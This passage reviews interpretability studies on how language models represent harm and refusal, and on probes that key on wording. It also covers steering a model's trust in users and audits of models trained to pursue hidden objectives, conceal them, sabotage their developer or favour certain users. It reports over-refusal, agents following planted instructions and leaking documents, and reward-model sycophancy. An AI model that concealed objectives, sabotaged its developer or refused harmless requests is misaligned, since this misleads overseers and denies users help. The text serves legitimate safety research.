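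The table shows which average the mistakes were usually closer to.

| Mistake | At the end of the request | At the end of the markers |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a harmful request | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Refused a harmless request | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by harm, while those at the end of the markers grouped mainly by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

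These are averages, and individual requests varied. Zhao and colleagues also averaged the score across layers and used it to classify single requests. Of the harmless requests that each model had refused, the score classified 100% as harmless for Llama 2, 78.5% for Llama 3 and 91.6% for Qwen2. So in most of these false refusals, the model's activations still resembled those for a harmless request.

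Among harmful requests that the models had answered, the score classed 93.9% as harmful for Llama 2, 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. Llama 2 seems to have usually represented the harm but answered anyway, while the other two may have failed to represent it in more than 40% of cases. These percentages depend on using zero as the dividing line, which Zhao and colleagues say may not be the best choice.

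### Asking whether a request could cause harm

To test for influence, the researchers computed two directions as differences between averages:

v_harm = μ_harmful − μ_harmless, at the end of the request

v_refuse = μ_refused − μ_answered, at the end of the markers

In the two-number example, the harmfulness direction is (4, 3) − (0, 5), or (4, −2). Adding it to a typical harmless request at (0, 5) gives (4, 3), which is where a typical harmful request would be.

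Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to as much as 94% and the refusal direction to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. A model might refuse because it judged the request harmful or because the steering pushed it directly towards words of refusal, so these refusals don't show that the two directions represent different things.

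Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which a judgement of harm and a habit of refusing lead to opposite answers. After each request, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also a word typical of refusals. Pushing the model towards refusing should leave that answer unchanged, while pushing it towards judging the request harmful should change the answer to "Certainly".

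| Direction added | Reply to a harmless request | Answer about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Helps | "No" |
| Refusal | Refuses | Generally still "No" |
| Harmfulness | Refuses more often | Shifts to "Certainly" |

The reverse test gave matching results. Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests led the model to answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The harmfulness direction made the model refuse ordinary requests. If it had only made agreeable words such as "Certainly" more likely, it should have made the model more willing to help. A judgement of harm explains both why the model refused requests and why it said they could cause harm. Harmfulness directions also varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. This fits the same explanation, since fraud and violence do different kinds of harm but a model can decline both in the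 same words.

The direction might still represent something cruder than harm, such as whether a request sounds dangerous. The harmful examples came from collections of plainly dangerous requests, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so the two groups differ in vocabulary and phrasing as well as in harm. A direction that represented only how a request sounds could also make a model refuse and say that the request might cause harm.

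### Probes misled by phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found this kind of problem in probes for malicious requests. They trained the probes on the activations of several Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy was above 98% when the test requests came from the same collections as the training requests, but it fell sharply on new collections. One probe for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5% to 41.7% on AdvBench, which contains only harmful requests, so the probe labelled more than half of them benign.

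The researchers compared their probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases. For each word or phrase, the classifier estimates how many times more likely it is to appear in a malicious request than in a benign one, then multiplies these ratios. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ratios are 3 for "how to", 2 for "make" and 20 for "bomb". If malicious and benign requests are equally common, a question containing all three has odds of 120 to 1 of being malicious. Replacing "bomb" with "bread", which has a ratio of 0.5, lowers the odds to 3 to 1, so the classifier would still label the question malicious.

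Classifiers based on word counts scored between 84% and 100% on the original collections, mostly above 95%, so a classifier can do well on them without understanding harm. This alone does not show that the probes relied on wording, because two methods can reach the same answers in different ways.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious requests with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe that detects harm should label these cleaned texts benign. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned texts. The table shows the percentage of texts that the probes labelled correctly when the malicious requests came from AdvBench.

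| Model | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The Llama probe classified about four in five harmless texts as malicious until their phrasing changed. Individual words also caused errors, with the probes flagging 40% to 80% of safe requests that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

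The cleaned texts may make the probes look worse than they are. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that resembled the original words, and one example it was given changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes". A probe might fail to classify such odd text as an ordinary benign request, and paraphrasing could have removed the oddness along with the phrasing.

The models did much better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked the models directly to classify requests. They were right at least 96.5% of the time on four collections. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise harm but the probes don't use this ability. That is plausible, but the models classified the original requests rather than the cleaned ones, so they could also have relied partly on alarming words.

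### What would settle the disagreement

The two papers do not directly contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues show that a direction in a model's activations can change its answer about harm, while Wang and colleagues show that a probe can label requests correctly without detecting harm. They also examined different positions in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found the clearest signal of harm at the end of the user's request, while the end of the prompt mostly reflected refusal. Some of the false alarms in *False Sense of Security* might therefore come from probes that detected that the model was about to refuse. This can't explain all the failures, because probes on models that had only been pretrained did about as badly on new collections.

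Both groups used harmless questions with alarming words from the XSTest collection. Zhao and colleagues scored only the questions that a model had refused, and their score put most of these on the harmless side. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged many of the questions as malicious. The two groups also used different models and classifiers, so their results aren't directly comparable.

A better test would apply Zhao and colleagues' method to requests in which harm and phrasing vary independently. For example, one man might want to get into his ex-girlfriend's phone to read her messages, and another into his own old phone to read his. Each request would appear once as a command and once as a question. The experimenter would compute the harmfulness direction from the commands and check whether it separates the harmful questions from the harmless ones. If it did so even for pairs that share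 nearly all their words, phrasing could not explain the result. Steering with that direction would then show whether it also changes the model's answer about harm. If the direction instead separated requests by phrasing, the original steering results would be evidence of a learned reaction to dangerous-sounding text.

### A direction for trusting the user

Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) used steering in *TRUSTMI* to change how much an assistant relies on what its users say. Their scenarios cover the user's ability, benevolence and integrity, following Mayer and colleagues. Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 conversations, each ending with a user's request and two possible replies. Both replies help the user and neither mentions trust, but only one depends on a claim the assistant can't check.

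For example, a user might say that she has backed up her laptop and ask how to reinstall its operating system. A trusting reply would go straight to the installation, while a distrustful one would start with how to make a backup. Both replies complete her request, so a model can shift from trust to distrust without refusing.

The researchers did not compute this direction as a difference of means. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted a separate direction for each layer until adding the directions favoured the trusting replies and subtracting them favoured the distrustful ones. The main part of the training objective uses the quantity

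m = log(p′_T / p_T) − log(p′_D / p_D)

where p_T and p_D are the original probabilities of the trusting and distrustful replies, and p′_T and p′_D are their probabilities after steering. If adding the directions doubles the probability of the trusting reply and halves that of the distrustful one, m is log 4, or about 1.39. Training pushes m up when the directions are added and down when they are subtracted.

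The method searches for directions that make replies more or less trusting, so success on the 1,800 training conversations would prove little. The researchers therefore tested the directions on the other 200 conversations, using six models from the Qwen 3.5, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 families. In every model, adding the directions made replies more trusting and subtracting them made replies less trusting, according to pairwise comparisons by another language model.

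Steering the models towards lower trust also reduced their harmful behaviour as agents in simulated tasks. This held for all six models, both when users made harmful requests and when an outsider had planted instructions in material the agent read. For Llama 3.1 70B, the score for harmful behaviour on users' requests fell from 25.5% to 11.2%. Raising trust generally had the opposite effect. Lowering trust moderately had little effect on how most models handled harmless tasks, but lowering it further could make them overcautious.

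Lowering trust protected agents from planted instructions only when the researchers steered the activations for outside material as well as for the user's messages. Raising trust made models more likely to leak confidential documents when an outsider asked for them, but not more likely to commit blackmail, which nobody had asked for. The steering therefore seems to affect how readily a model acts on what others say, rather than how well it behaves in general.

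Lasnier and colleagues caution that a steering effect alone would not show that trust has a unique direction, or one separate from related concepts. One reason is that directions learned by steering the user's message and by steering the assistant's reply had similar effects but low cosine similarity to each other. The directions may also capture doubt or sycophancy, though they were nearly at right angles to refusal and sycophancy directions from earlier work, and steering along those earlier directions did not reproduce the safety results. In one model, the directions learned from English, Chinese, Spanish and French versions had similarities of 0.56 to 0.64, so the effect does not depend entirely on English wording.

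The experiment shows that researchers can raise or lower a model's trust, but not what makes the model trust one user more than another. To find out, they could measure where unsteered activations fall along the learned directions. For example, they could compare the babysitter whose story matches the parents' letter with the one whose story the letter contradicts. If the activations for both fell at the same point, the model would be responding to the babysitters' warm words and not to the evidence.

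### Reading trust without steering

Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, looked for signs of trust in three unsteered models, using 1,400 personal accounts of consumer experiences that readers had rated for trustworthiness. They trained a separate probe on every attention head, a component that combines information from different tokens. The best probes distinguished high ratings from low ones with 66.5% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, 61.8% in Qwen2.5 7B and 66.9% in Mistral 7B.

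This signal is weak, especially for Qwen. The test set contained 280 accounts, a fifth of the total, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. If high and low ratings were equally common, the best of a thousand independent probes guessing at random would score about 60%.

Yeo and colleagues infer that the models learned these cues during pretraining, citing their finding that further training on the ratings sharpened the signal without moving it to other parts of the model. But all three models had already been trained to follow instructions, which could have produced some of the signal. The ratings also measure how trustworthy writers seemed to readers, not whether they told the truth. And the researchers did not use steering to test the signal's effect, so the study does not show that it affects whom a model believes.

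### Audits of models with a known bias

Researchers can test their methods on a model in which they have planted a hidden preference. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to follow the biases of its reward system and to conceal this. The model's preference is proxy-driven by design, because it aims for whatever earns a high score, even where the scoring system is wrong. According to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, three of four teams discovered the objective without being told what it was. The 2025 study also introduced a technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information it withholds as an assistant.

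Sheshadri and colleagues extended the method to 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. They instilled each behaviour with example conversations in some models and with documents describing it in others, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, so the success rates are higher than they would be for a single guess. The table shows the effect of adding some of the tools to ordinary chat. "Helper" means that another model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool.

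| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given opening, with helper | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked without access to activations. For models that were trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession, tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models given the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points, however the researchers had instilled the behaviour.

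One planted behaviour was favouritism based on identity, in which the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that used activations helped. But when the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With the milder training against confession, the investigator identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs for the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 for the one trained on conversations.

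Honesty steering did worse than chat alone, partly because steered models often output confessions to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort pursuing them. Anyone who accepted such a confession without checking it could report a bias that the unsteered model lacks.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases that resemble the cues in the experiments on dialect and faces. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, choose aggressive treatment for young patients or choose low doses for Asian patients. The training also included cases without the relevant characteristic, where the model learned to give the original answer. After seeing ten answers from cases where the bias was present, an automated auditor investigated 163 versions.

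The auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Three tools that used activations helped it find the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered its score for the age bias by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Without such tools, its success correlated strongly with how often a model mentioned the patient's characteristic in its written reasoning (ρ = 0.79). *Pando* (2026) similarly found that questioning models worked at least as well as examining their activations when the models explained their decisions faithfully, but that some internal methods helped when the explanations were missing or misleading.

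Audits can also succeed when a model is not trained to hide its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that another agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations at once. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that current tools for interpreting activations have not clearly helped such agents.

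*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to preferences that models pick up by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. A prejudice absorbed from a large and varied body of text may be spread more widely and so be harder to find.
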